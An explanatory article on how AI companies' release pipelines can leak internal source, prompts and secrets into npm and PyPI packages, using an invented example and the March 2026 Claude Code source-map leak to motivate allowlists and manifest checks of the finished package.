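# Release pipelines that keep internal source and secrets out of published AI software

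## How AI software is packaged and what a release can disclose

Much of what AI companies' customers install is ordinary client software, such as command-line agents that edit code on a user's computer, software development kits (SDKs) that let other programs call a model, and plugins for code editors. Companies distribute a good deal of it through public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), which store packages and let anyone download them. A release pipeline is the series of mostly automated steps that turns a company's internal source code into the package in the registry. When a step goes wrong, the package can expose internal source code, prompts or passwords, as happened with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in March 2026.

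Several controls could catch such a mistake, including lists of permitted files, signed build records and a second person's approval. Their designers were mostly trying to stop attackers from tampering with software on its way to users. It is less clear how well they catch a company's own mistakes, and that depends a lot on where in the pipeline the mistake happens.

### From source repository to user

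A program starts in a repository, the versioned store of its source files. When a developer saves a set of changes, the version control system records a commit, which is a snapshot with its own identifier. Colleagues can review the commit before it goes into a release. Passwords and keys should not be in the repository, so developers usually keep them in environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to a running program) or in a local file named `.env`, which they set the version control system to ignore.

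In the next stage, the automated build, a build service such as GitHub Actions fetches a commit onto a fresh machine and runs a fixed list of instructions called the workflow. The sample workflow in npm's publishing guide starts when someone labels a commit with a version tag. It fetches the source, installs the libraries the program depends on, builds the program, runs the tests and publishes the package. No step between the tests and publication checks what the finished package contains. The tests can't replace this check, because a program with a password inside it still works.

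The build for a JavaScript program usually includes bundling, which combines many source files into one or a few. The documentation for Bun, a JavaScript toolkit with a built-in bundler, gives an example in which two tiny source files become a single file of about 20,000 lines, because the bundler also copies in the libraries they use. The bundler can also minify the result, which means shortening names and removing whatever the computer does not need. A patient reader can still work out what minified code does, but slowly.

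A bundler can also include things that are not code. If a source file imports a text file, Bun copies the whole text into the bundle as a string, including any system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its model) kept in that file. When Bun's `env` option is set to `inline`, the bundler also replaces each reference to an environment variable with the variable's value, in plain text. A narrower setting inlines only variables whose names begin with a chosen prefix, which a team can reserve for harmless values. In a bug report on GitHub (2024), a Bun user described embedding secrets in a build "without realising", through inlining that the user had not wanted. The user worked around the problem by moving the `.env` file elsewhere and building in an emptied environment.

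Minified code is hard to read and debug, so developers use source maps, which are files that link positions in the bundled code back to the original source. Ecma International's *Source map format specification* (2026) defines their fields. `sources` lists the original files, `names` lists the original names of variables and functions, and `mappings` is a long string of encoded numbers. A full entry in that string has five numbers, which identify the column in the bundled line, the original file, the line in that file, the column in that line, and the original name. An optional field, `sourcesContent`, can hold the complete text of every original file, including comments. If a bundler fills it in, a short script can write the source back out as files. A map without `sourcesContent` can still reveal file paths and function names.

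A build setting determines whether a source map is created. Bun makes none by default. Its `linked` and `external` settings write the map to a separate file, conventionally named by adding `.map` to the bundle's name. Its `inline` setting appends the encoded map to the bundle itself, so there is no extra file to show that the map is there. The esbuild bundler has an option to leave out `sourcesContent`, according to the manual page that Debian distributes.

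Packing turns the folder that the build leaves behind into the artifact, the file that users download. On npm this is a compressed archive called a tarball, and on PyPI it is often a "wheel". Each npm package needs a file called `package.json`, which describes the program, as npm's *About packages and modules* explains. The publisher decides what else to include, but npm's *Developers* guide warns that "pretty much everything in that folder will be exposed by default", apart from some standard exclusions such as the `.git` directory. If the folder contains secrets, the guide recommends either adding a file that lists exclusions or publishing from a fresh checkout of the repository. A fresh checkout leaves out stray files on a developer's laptop, but not files that the build itself creates, such as source maps. The guide also describes a command, `npm pack`, that produces the tarball locally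 so the publisher can inspect it before release.

The workflow then uploads the artifact to a registry. Registries differ in how much of the build process they control and record. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, contrast npm and PyPI with Debian, a Linux distribution that builds packages on its own machines from source that maintainers submit. On npm and PyPI, maintainers build packages wherever they like and upload the finished files, and the registry keeps no authoritative record of the build. The registry therefore can't tell which files a lab meant to keep private. Only the lab can catch a file included by mistake, and it must do so before uploading, because an ordinary publish makes the new version available to users immediately, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*.

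Two newer mechanisms belong to this step, trusted publishing and provenance attestations. Trusted publishing replaces the password or token that a build service would otherwise store. npm instead accepts a short-lived credential issued to a workflow that the package's owner has named in advance. Since September 2026 an owner can name several workflows, as GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source revision and build workflow produced an artifact. npm's *Generating provenance statements* notes that an attestation does not guarantee the absence of malicious code, but gives developers a link they can follow and audit. As of September 2025, npm did not generate attestations for packages built from private repositories, even if the package was public. This excluded any lab that published a client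 but kept its source closed.

According to npm's manual as distributed by Debian, the publisher's software sends the registry a hash of the tarball at publication, and later installs check the file they receive against it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any byte of the file changes. The downloaded tarball is an ordinary archive, so anyone can unpack it without running the program, and some people do so routinely. Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks changes in AI products, has a page titled *install.cjs* that reproduces the installation script from version 2.1.198 of Claude Code's npm package and lists the package's eight files.

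Withdrawing a bad release does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. npm's unpublish policy also bars anyone from ever reusing a version number, so the correction has to go out under a new one.

A single release may also consist of several artifacts. Claude Code's npm package now installs a compiled program, which npm fetches from a separate package for each of eight platforms, according to Anthropic's *Advanced setup* page. Compiling a program also does little to hide the text inside it. The Bun user who reported the embedded secrets was building a compiled program, and a plain text search found a match in it.

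### What a lab wants to keep inside

The largest item a release can disclose is usually the source code of the agent harness, the program around the model that assembles prompts, runs commands on the user's computer and asks for permission before risky ones. Competitors can learn from how it works, and attackers can study the permission checks with the help of the developers' comments. System prompts show how a company steers its model, and code for unreleased features reveals its product plans. Internal model names may indicate what the company is testing, and outsiders could start probing at its internal endpoints (the network addresses of its servers).

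A credential, such as an API key or cloud token, is useful immediately to anyone who finds it, whereas source code has to be studied first. But the owner can make a leaked credential useless by revoking it, which isn't possible with source code.

The harness has to run on the user's machine, so the release includes its minified code. If the client assembles the system prompt, the release has to include the prompt too. A lab that wants to keep a prompt secret should keep it on its servers. The client can reasonably omit the readable source and its comments, code for unannounced features, and anything that gives access to an internal system.

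Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that make up most of its value, are normally absent from these packages because the client has no use for them. The model runs on the company's servers, and the client sends it text over the network. The requirements that Anthropic lists for Claude Code fit this picture: an internet connection and 4 GB of memory, far too little to run a leading model. So a packaging mistake in a client does not in itself release the model. A leaked credential might still lead further in, depending on what it opens. (Open-weight models are another matter, since their developers publish the weights on purpose.)

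### Integrity and confidentiality

A release should have both integrity, meaning that nobody altered the artifact, and confidentiality, meaning that the artifact contains nothing that should have stayed internal. An artifact can pass every integrity test and still contain internal source code or secrets.

Users can run an integrity check to confirm that their copy of Claude Code is the program Anthropic released. For each release, Anthropic publishes a manifest, a file that lists a SHA-256 hash for each platform's program, and from version 2.1.89 onward it signs the manifest with a cryptographic key. The user downloads the public key, compares its fingerprint with the published one, and uses the key to verify the manifest's signature. They then compute the hash of their copy and compare it with the one in the manifest. The npm registry similarly signs each package's name, version and hash,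 as npm's *About registry signatures* describes.

If a company's build puts a password into the program before anyone computes the hash, all of these checks will still correctly succeed, because the user has the file that the company released. The hash covers the password along with the rest of the file, so the checks also ensure that each user receives an accurate copy of the password.

A hash check does not catch tampering that happens before the hash is computed. Solarin and colleagues distinguish a publishing compromise, in which an attacker obtains credentials and uploads a malicious artifact directly, from a build compromise, in which the attacker subverts the build tools, dependencies, scripts or build service and injects code while the artifact is being made. After a build compromise, the company computes the hash from a file that already contains the injected code, so the hash matches.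 Someone has to compare the artifact with its source to detect the tampering.

An integrity check always compares a release with a reference: a published hash, a signature or the reviewed source code. A confidentiality check has no reference until somebody writes down what the release should or must not contain. A secret feature bundled by mistake is genuine code from the company's own developers and repository, and the only problem is that the company did not mean to publish it yet.

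### An invented example: example-agent 3.2.0

In this invented example, an AI lab publishes a command-line coding agent on npm as example-agent, and version 3.2.0 should contain five files.

| File | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `package.json` | a few KB | Name, version and settings |
| `README.md` | a few KB | Instructions for users |
| `LICENSE.md` | a few KB | Terms of use |
| `cli.js` | 9 MB | The agent itself, bundled and minified |
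| search program | 4 MB | A compiled tool for searching the user's files |

The release that goes out has four faults.

| Fault | What is wrong | Is there an extra file? | Is the material in the lab's source? | Goal it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The package includes `cli.js.map`, a 50 MB source map | Yes | Yes, the map holds the full source | Confidentiality |
| B | A live cloud token sits inside `cli.js` | No | No, only the name of the variable | Confidentiality |
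| C | `cli.js` contains a module for an unannounced feature | No | Yes | Confidentiality |
| D | `cli.js` contains a line that the build machine added | No | No | Integrity |

Fault A requires two ordinary decisions. Someone turns on source maps, perhaps to make crash reports readable, and the packing step is set to include everything in the folder. It is the easiest of the four faults to notice because the unpacked release grows from about 13 MB to about 63 MB.

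The token in fault B was stored in an environment variable on the build machine, and the bundler inlined its value into the artifact. A reviewer reading the source would have seen only a reference to the variable and had no reason to object. The token is also easy to miss in the artifact, where it takes up a few dozen of the file's nine million characters.

Fault C comes from a wrong build setting. Developers often keep unfinished features in the main source code behind a flag that the bundler evaluates. Bun's bundler replaces each check of the flag with "true" or "false" and deletes the branch that can no longer run. With the flag off, the unannounced module should disappear from `cli.js`, but the lab built 3.2.0 with the flag on.

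Fault D is the build compromise that Solarin and colleagues describe. An attacker breaks into a tool on the build machine, and the tool inserts one line into `cli.js` after the reviewers have finished reviewing the source. The agent still starts, answers and passes its tests, as it does with the other three faults.

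## The Claude Code source leak of March 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic made a mistake much like Fault A in the invented example. It published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm with a 59.8 MB source map, `cli.js.map`, in the package. Anyone could use the map to recover about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of TypeScript, the variant of JavaScript Anthropic uses to write Claude Code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the release included "some internal source code" and said it exposed no credentials or sensitive customer data.

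### Publication and discovery

Reports differ on whether the release came out on 30 or 31 March. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026) quotes the npm registry's entry for version 2.1.88, which gives a publication time of 22:36 UTC on 30 March. That was mid-afternoon in California and already 31 March in much of Asia. *Inside Claude Code* also gives 30 March. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* gives 31 March, and VentureBeat (2026) reported that the version had gone live that morning, but both probably give the date of the discovery instead of the release.

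Chaofan Shou, a security researcher and an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, announced the find on X at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time on 31 March, according to VentureBeat. By then the map had been public for almost ten hours. Anthropic published version 2.1.89 about fifteen hours after Shou's post. As of 5 April, the registry still listed 2.1.88, but its download link returned a "not found" error.

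Finding the map took no special skill, since anyone who unpacked the tarball would have seen a file more than four times the size of the program. This ratio is an estimate based on the 13.2 MB `cli.js` in version 2.1.92, from a few days later.

### What the map contained

Reports differ on how the source got out. According to Trend Micro, the map itself contained the source, in its `sourcesContent` field. Axios and InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* reported instead that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage. The difference matters because, if the map held only a link, Anthropic could have deleted the archive, making the map useless to anyone who had not already downloaded the source.

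The map contained the source. According to a repository description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the repository's owner rebuilt the code from the map alone, which would have been impossible if the map had held only a link. The owner compared the result with another circulating copy, and all 1,902 files found in both matched by hash. The description also mentions third-party code recovered from `sourcesContent`. An archive probably existed as well, since Shou's post linked to one and Trend Micro mentions a public storage bucket alongside the embedded source. If so, deleting the archive would still have left the source available in the map.

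The source map disclosed unreleased features that even a careful inspection of `cli.js` would not have found. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) counted 44 feature flags, many of them guarding finished code that Anthropic's public builds leave out. One was for KAIROS, an assistant that keeps working in the background without waiting for instructions. The bundler had removed this code from `cli.js` as intended, but a source map stores the original files as they were before the bundler removed anything. Some developers thought the reaction to the leak was overblown, and InfoQ quotes one who argued that anyone who really wanted the code "already had it", because the package had always included the minified program, with its prompts in readable text. This is a fair point for much of the code, although the map added the original names, comments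 and file structure.

The source also included an "Undercover Mode", instructions that stop Claude from mentioning internal codenames when Anthropic's staff use it on public projects. Anthropic had considered leaks through the model's writing, but this one came through the packaging. Another commenter whom InfoQ quotes worried that attackers could more easily get around a defence against malicious instructions once they knew where in the program it applies.

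The leaked files covered only one client program, and *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* found no public evidence that the package exposed model weights, Anthropic's server systems or its other repositories.

### Competing explanations

Many early reports blamed Bun, the bundler Anthropic uses for Claude Code. Anthropic has acquired Bun's maker. InfoQ, Trend Micro and AkitaOnRails wrote that Bun creates source maps unless a developer turns them off, but according to Bun's documentation, they are off by default.

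NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* argued for a more specific version of this theory, in which a known bug made Bun generate source maps even when developers had turned off development mode. According to AkitaOnRails, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affected Bun's server for web pages, which Claude Code does not use. Sumner had an interest in clearing Bun, but the proposed fix supports his reply. *fix(html): disable source maps in production mode for HTML bundles* (robobun, 2026), an automated contribution to Bun's repository, changed only the code that bundles and serves web pages.

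Even if Bun had made the map unprompted, something must also have let it into the package. Trend Micro blamed a missing line in `.npmignore`, the file that lists what npm should leave out, while AkitaOnRails thought the cause was either that or a wrong bundler setting. Both are reasonable guesses based on the finished package, since the build configuration was private.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave Anthropic's account on X. The blog post *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* quotes him as writing, "No, can confirm it was not related to bun." ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* gives the actual cause in its headline. The Times of India's *Anthropic's Boris Cherny who made Doomsday prediction for engineers wants more automation* adds that someone missed this step and that nobody lost their job over it. Cherny said such a mistake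 is "never an individual's fault" and comes from the process, the culture or the infrastructure.

Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, spoke of "process errors" connected with the company's fast release cycle, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*. The registry's records also show a fast cycle, in which Anthropic published five versions, from 2.1.88 to 2.1.92, in little more than four days. If each release depends on someone remembering a step, and releases happen nearly every day, someone will eventually forget it.

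*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Roy Paz, an outside researcher at LayerX Security, suspected someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. Its denial deserves more weight because Paz was judging from the leaked material and could not see the pipeline. But the denial is not very reassuring, because if the normal safeguards were in place and working, they still let through a 59.8 MB source map that should not have been there. Most likely, no automatic check examined the contents of the finished package, and keeping the map out depended on a manual step.

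### The exposure of February 2025

Anthropic had made much the same mistake a year earlier. Nolan reported that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025, and that Anthropic then removed the software and took the public code down. InfoQ describes several versions from 2025 that contained full source maps before Anthropic withdrew them. This may be why InfoQ says the 2026 leak was reportedly the third of its kind, while Axios calls it the second.

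Copies had already spread by the time Anthropic acted. In a March 2025 notice, Anthropic (2025) asked GitHub to remove a repository called `dnakov/claude-code` and its forks, which are linked copies that other users make. GitHub disabled 438 repositories. A second notice from Anthropic (2025) concerned OpenAGI, a rival coding assistant built within weeks of the first exposure. Its developer openly described building it from TypeScript extracted from the official package and removing the login requirement. GitHub disabled 15 repositories in that case.

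Withdrawing the affected versions dealt with the files that had already leaked, but it did not stop the next build from leaking them again. In the invented example, the lab could delete `cli.js.map` from example-agent 3.2.0 and publish a clean 3.2.1. If the bundler still makes maps and the packing step still takes everything in the folder, the map will be back in 3.2.2 unless someone remembers to delete it again. A lasting fix would change the build to keep the map out of the folder, or automatically stop the release when a package contains one. Ideally it would do both, because a later change to the build could undo the first measure unnoticed.

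Thirteen months after the first exposure, the package again contained a source map. Either Anthropic had added no automatic check for maps after the 2025 exposure, or the check no longer worked or did not cover this release. Such a check also needs to be tested, which a team can do simply by putting a harmless map into a trial package and confirming that the release stops.

### Anthropic's remedy

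Cherny's answer was more automation. ITPro reported that the team had already made "a few improvements to the automation" and had a couple more on the way. According to The Times of India, the team also planned to have Claude check its own deployments.

If the leak happened because someone forgot a step, automating that step makes sense, since a script runs it every time. But a script will also repeat a wrong setting every time, so automation prevents a leak like this only if it includes a check of the finished package before the upload.

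It is less clear what Claude adds. A one-line script will always find a file whose name ends in `.map`. A language model could be more useful for finding things that no simple rule describes, such as a module for an unannounced feature, though it can also overlook them. Claude's usefulness also depends largely on whether it can stop a release or only comment on it, and Cherny did not say which in his reported remarks.

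Later packages did not include the source map. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* examined version 2.1.92 and found no map file and no line in `cli.js` pointing to one. Anthropic's changelog for versions 2.1.89 to 2.1.92 did not mention the leak. Version 2.1.89 was the first with a signed manifest, though a signature would not have kept the map out of the package.

By 5 April, Anthropic's public instructions discouraged installing Claude Code through npm, where the source had leaked, and recommended an install script or other package managers. The later switch to a compiled program leaves fewer separate files to check on npm, but the program itself still needs checking.

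### Why Anthropic could not recall the release

Removing version 2.1.88 from npm stopped new downloads from npm but did little else to contain the leak. Some companies install packages through a mirror, a server that stores copies of the registry's packages, and a mirror can keep supplying a version after npm has removed it. Most people who wanted the code did not need npm, because others had put it on GitHub within hours. *Inside Claude Code* reported more than 40,000 forks.

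Anthropic turned to takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove infringing copies. GitHub's handling of forks made it harder to target only the infringing copies. GitHub once disabled every fork along with the repository it came from. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* announced that copyright owners would have to list each fork, because forks can differ a great deal from the original. GitHub can still disable a whole network of forks, as its note on the March 2025 notice shows. It did so in that case because the network contained more than 100 repositories and Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent.

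In 2026 the same allegation led GitHub to disable about 8,100 repositories, including many that contained no leaked code. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the developer Theo lost a fork whose only change was an edit to a skill, a set of instructions that the agent can load. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called takedowns of this kind "neither OK, nor legal". The next day Anthropic asked GitHub to restore everything except the main repository with the leaked code and 96 forks it had listed individually, according to AkitaOnRails. Cherny said the wider removal was "not intentional", and Thariq Shihipar, also of Anthropic, attributed it to "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*.

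Better-targeted takedown notices would still have missed many copies. People also stored the code on decentralised platforms that ignore takedown requests, according to wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*. Notices also work best against literal copies, and the same post describes how the developer Sigrid Jin began rewriting the program's core architecture.

One rewrite, Claw-Code, moved the project into Python and Rust. By 2 April it had more than 140,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, and more than 100,000 forks. Its legal position is uncertain. Copyright protects the way a program is written, but not its ideas or general design. Companies that want to copy a design safely use a "clean room", in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original builds from it. AkitaOnRails pointed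 out that Claw-Code does not meet this standard, because its own documentation describes studying the leaked code directly. Anthropic could perhaps have challenged it on those grounds, but a dispute over a rewrite is slower and less certain than a takedown notice against a copy. Neither could undo what competitors had learned about Anthropic's unreleased features.

Criminals also used the leak to spread malware. Trend Micro found that within 24 hours they were offering "leaked Claude Code" downloads on GitHub that installed Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. The group had been running the same scheme since at least February under the names of more than 25 other products. Trend Micro counted 104 repositories created with related keywords in the week after the leak and confirmed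 that two distributed malware. Some of the malicious pages appeared near the top of Google's results, both for people looking for the source code and for people who had only searched for "Claude Code download".

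## Listing the files that may ship

A stray file, such as the source map in Claude Code 2.1.88, can leak only if the packing step includes it. Publishers can control that step with a denylist, which includes every file except those it names, or an allowlist, which includes only the files it names. npm and the main Python tools support both, and it is easy to misunderstand how the tools combine the two lists.

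### How npm chooses files

npm's allowlist is the `files` field in `package.json`, which holds file names, folder names and patterns. The field is optional. According to npm's *package.json*, leaving it out has the same effect as writing `["*"]`, which includes everything in the folder.

The denylist is a file called `.npmignore`. If a package has none, npm uses `.gitignore`, which lists the files Git ignores. If a folder has both, npm reads only `.npmignore`, according to its publishing instructions. Suppose a project has no `files` field, and its `.gitignore` lists `.env`, where the developers keep their passwords. npm leaves `.env` out of the package. Then someone adds an `.npmignore` with the single line `tests/` to make the package smaller. npm stops reading `.gitignore`, and the next release includes `.env`.

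Whatever files the publisher lists, npm always includes `package.json`, the README, the licence and any files named in the `main` and `bin` fields, which identify the program's entry point and commands. It never includes `.git` or `.npmrc`, a settings file that can hold registry credentials. It also leaves out some unneeded files, such as editors' temporary files, unless the publisher asks for them. These default exclusions don't cover `.env` or source maps.

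In the invented example, `cli.js` is the command that users run, so `bin` names it and npm includes it automatically, along with `package.json`, the README and the licence. With a `files` list containing one entry, for the search program, the package would contain exactly the five intended files.

If a package has a `files` list, npm disregards an `.npmignore` at the top level of the package but obeys one inside a listed folder, according to the README of npm's file-selection library. So a package with `"files": ["dist"]` and the line `*.map` in its top-level `.npmignore` still ships every source map in `dist`. A reviewer who saw that line could easily think the maps were excluded. Older advice may be wrong on this point because the library's rules changed in version 6.0.0.

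Trend Micro and *VibeGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes release checks for AI-written code, both suggest that a missing `.npmignore` entry may have caused the Claude Code leak. But if the package had a `files` list, adding the entry to the top-level `.npmignore` would not have prevented the leak.

### Python source distributions and wheels

A Python project usually publishes a source distribution, from which others can build the package, and a wheel, which is ready to install. The rules for which files go into each are different, and they also vary by build tool.

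By default, setuptools, a widely used build tool, includes the project's Python modules, some tests, the README, the licence and a few configuration files in a source distribution. A file called `MANIFEST.in` can add or remove files with commands that run in order. In an example from setuptools' *Controlling files in the distribution*, one command adds the whole `tests` folder and the next removes compiled Python files. If the developer swaps the two lines, the removal runs first, and any compiled files in `tests` ship. The same guide recommends adding whole folders and then removing the excess, which amounts to a denylist inside each folder.

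The rules for data files, meaning files that are not Python code, matter to AI companies because a system prompt may be stored as a text file. According to setuptools' *Data Files Support*, they depend on `MANIFEST.in` and three settings. Two of the settings, `package-data` and `exclude-package-data`, are lists of patterns, and the third, `include-package-data`, is a switch.

- A source distribution contains a data file if `MANIFEST.in` adds it, or if the file matches `package-data` without matching `exclude-package-data`.
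- A wheel never contains a file that matches `exclude-package-data`. It contains any other data file that matches `package-data`, and also those that `MANIFEST.in` adds, provided the switch is on.

Suppose `MANIFEST.in` includes every text file, and a developer adds `internal-prompt.txt` to `exclude-package-data`. The exclusion keeps the prompt out of the wheel, but `MANIFEST.in` still puts it in the source distribution. A lab that inspected only the wheel would therefore publish the prompt.

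Plugins and file lists from earlier builds can also change which files ship. The setuptools-scm plugin adds every file that version control tracks. *Can I exclude files in sdist when using build frontend with setuptools*, a post on Python's forum, describes a project whose exclusions stopped working after it added the plugin, which it needed only for its version number. setuptools also reuses a list of files from earlier builds, so a file can keep shipping after someone removes it from the configuration. Building from a fresh checkout avoids this problem.

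By default, Hatch puts every file that version control does not ignore into a source distribution, and it always includes `.gitignore` and the project's custom build script, according to Hatch's *Source distribution builder*. Its `only-include` option limits the selection to named paths, but its `force-include` option can add files from anywhere on the computer. Hatch's *Build configuration* gives an example that copies a file from the user's home directory.

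The build tool that comes with uv, a Python package manager, is closer to an allowlist. It starts from a short set of inclusions, and exclusions always override them, as Astral's *The uv build backend* explains. But one of those inclusions is the module's entire folder, so a stray file there will ship.

### When a build creates a new kind of file

A denylist blocks only the files its author thought of. If the build starts creating another kind of file, no rule matches it, so it ships without an error message. Engineers call this failing open. An allowlist fails closed, meaning the packing step leaves out a new file until somebody adds it to the list. If the program needs that file, the program will probably break in testing, provided the tests run on the packed version.

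Claude Code saves the shell commands that a user has approved to `.claude/settings.local.json`, inside the project folder, and those commands can contain passwords or keys. The security company Lakera points out in *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* that the file may be published with the project if the project is an npm package. A denylist written before Claude Code existed is very unlikely to include this new kind of file.

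Lakera scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Thirty-three of these files, across 30 packages, contained live credentials. A new developer tool can therefore get private files into hundreds of packages without the publishers noticing. The figures don't show how many of the 428 packages had a `files` list, so we can't use them to measure how much allowlists reduce the risk.

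A denylist therefore needs updating for as long as the project keeps changing. People forget to do this, and *VibeGuard* argues that AI coding assistants make the problem worse because they write an exclusion file on request but do not update it when new file types appear.

With an allowlist, a publisher can forget to include a file users need. The changelog of a tool that copies `.gitignore` rules into `.npmignore`, shown on Yarn's website, has an entry about avoiding "the dangerous 'files' field". The entry gives no reason, but the concern is probably broken packages. npm's own developers, however, switched to an allowlist in 2021. Their commit message, reproduced in Coveralls (2021), describes replacing a "sprawling .npmignore file" with a `files` list as the recommended practice.

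For a lab with closed source, the allowlist is the better choice. If a release is missing a file, the lab can publish another version, but it can't take back source code that people have downloaded. It can also catch most missing files before publishing by installing the tarball in an empty folder and running the program, as Copes recommends in *Inspect the package tarball*.

### Entries that let in too much

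An allowlist can still include files that nobody has considered. If `files` contains the name of a folder, npm includes everything in that folder and its subfolders. The usual entry is `dist`, where many builds put their output, and bundlers tend to put source maps there too. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) shows a typical `dist` folder, with the minified file `main.abc123.js` next to its source map, `main.abc123.js.map`.

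In an example from Copes, the `files` list has three entries (`dist`, the README and the licence), but the tarball has nine files, including two source maps. Copes wants the maps in that package, but the same list in a closed-source project would publish its code.

An allowlist with an entry like `dist` restricts the rest of the project but accepts anything inside `dist`. The build writes its output there, so new kinds of files are most likely to appear in the folder that the list does not restrict. A lab should name each file or use a narrow pattern. For example, `dist/*.js` matches `dist/cli.js` but not `dist/cli.js.map`, because the latter does not end in `.js`.

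### Checking the finished package

A careful `files` list still only instructs the packing tool, and the result may not be what the publisher expected. Package managers can interpret the same patterns differently, according to the description of a packing library on Socket. So the lab should also check the finished package against a release manifest, an approved record of every file it should contain. The procedure is short:

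1. Build the program and pack it into a tarball with `npm pack`.
2. Compute the tarball's hash, then unpack the tarball into an empty folder.
3. List the path, size, type and hash of everything in it. Call the set of file paths *A*, for actual.
4. Load the approved manifest from the reviewed repository. Call its set of file paths *E*, for expected.
5. Stop the release if *A* − *E* is not empty, which means the package has an unexpected file, or if *E* − *A* is not empty, which means a file is missing.
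6. Stop the release if any file has the wrong type, or if its size or the total size is outside the permitted range.
7. Stop the release if any file with an approved hash has a different hash.
8. Confirm that the tarball's hash has not changed since step 2, and upload that same tarball.

Step 5 must check for both missing and extra files. Developers have more reason to look for missing files, because those break the program. When a contributor to OpenAI's coding agent Codex shortened its `files` list, they packed the program and confirmed that the README and the `bin` folder were still there. That test was sensible for the change, but it would not have revealed an extra file.

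The type in step 3 records whether an entry is an ordinary file, a folder or a symbolic link, which is a pointer to another file. npm never packs symbolic links, so finding one would suggest that another tool made or altered the tarball.

`npm pack --dry-run` lists the files without creating a tarball. With the `--json` option, it also gives each file's size and permissions. Sample output on Ecosyste.ms shows that it gives hashes only for the whole tarball, so the checking script has to compute a hash for each file itself.

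The lab can set the paths, types and size ranges before the build. It can also set the hash of any file that the build copies unchanged, such as the licence, by computing it from the reviewed source. If the lab ships the same compiled search program in many releases, it can approve that program's hash once.

Nobody knows the hash of `cli.js` in advance, because the bundler creates a new `cli.js` for each release. If the lab copied the hash from the finished build into the manifest, the comparison would always succeed, even if the file contained a password. The expected hash has to come from somewhere else, such as a second build on a separate machine.

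### Running the check on example-agent 3.2.0

Before building example-agent 3.2.0, the lab might have approved a manifest like the one below. The last column shows what the check would find in the package.

| Path | Permitted size | Source of approved hash | Size in 3.2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `package.json` | 1–10 KB | Reviewed source | A few KB |
| `README.md` | 1–20 KB | Reviewed source | A few KB |
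| `LICENSE.md` | 1–20 KB | Reviewed source | A few KB |
| `cli.js` | 8–10 MB | None | 9 MB |
| search program | 3.5–4.5 MB | Earlier approval | 4 MB |
| `cli.js.map` | Not permitted | None | 50 MB |
| Whole package | 12–15 MB | None | 63 MB |

The check catches Fault A, the source map, twice, because *A* − *E* contains `cli.js.map` and the total size of 63 MB is far above the 15 MB limit.

The size limits would matter more if the bundler had appended the map to `cli.js`, because *A* and *E* would then be identical. Encoding the map as text makes it about a third larger, so `cli.js` would grow from 9 MB to roughly 76 MB and fail the size check.

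The other three faults pass because they are all inside `cli.js`, which the manifest permits. The cloud token in Fault B adds only a few dozen characters. The unannounced module in Fault C might add 30 KB, or about 0.3%, and the attacker's line in Fault D adds less than that. A size range tight enough to detect these additions would also stop nearly every ordinary release.

So if the lab removes the map and reruns the check, the package passes even though it still contains a live token, a secret feature and an attacker's code.

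### How the check can fail

The easiest way to defeat the check is to regenerate the manifest on every build, because *E* is then a copy of *A* and the two always match. Python wheels contain a file list of this kind, called `RECORD`, which gives the hash of almost every file in the wheel. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Binary distribution format* requires installers to reject a wheel containing a file that `RECORD` does not list. This detects damage to the wheel after the build, but not a source map that was in the folder when the build tool wrote `RECORD`, because the tool lists the map along with everything else.

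Teams may be tempted to regenerate the manifest if the check raises too many false alarms. Some bundlers put a hash of a file's content in its name, as in `main.abc123.js`, so a check against exact names would fail at almost every release. The team can turn this feature off for the release build, or approve the pattern `main.*.js` and require exactly one file to match it. The pattern still excludes the source map, whose name ends in `.map`.

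When the manifest is stored in the repository, any change to it appears in a commit. But a developer can turn on source maps and add `cli.js.map` to the manifest in the same commit, perhaps to make the failing check pass. The manifest is a much stronger control if someone else has to approve changes to it.

A team can also check one tarball and publish another. It might run `npm pack`, inspect the result, and then run `npm publish` in the project folder, which packs the folder a second time. According to npm's *scripts*, the `prepublishOnly` script runs for `npm publish` but not for `npm pack`. If that script rebuilds the program with source maps on, the published tarball contains a source map that the inspected one did not. npm does not save the published tarball locally, so the team would have to download its own release to see the difference.

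A lab can fix this by giving npm the tarball itself, with `npm publish ./example-agent-3.2.0.tgz`. In version 9.2.0, npm's *publish.js* runs `prepublishOnly` only when the publisher supplies a folder. A lab on a newer version should test this. It can also compare the hash that npm sends to the registry with the one from step 2, though by then the release is public.

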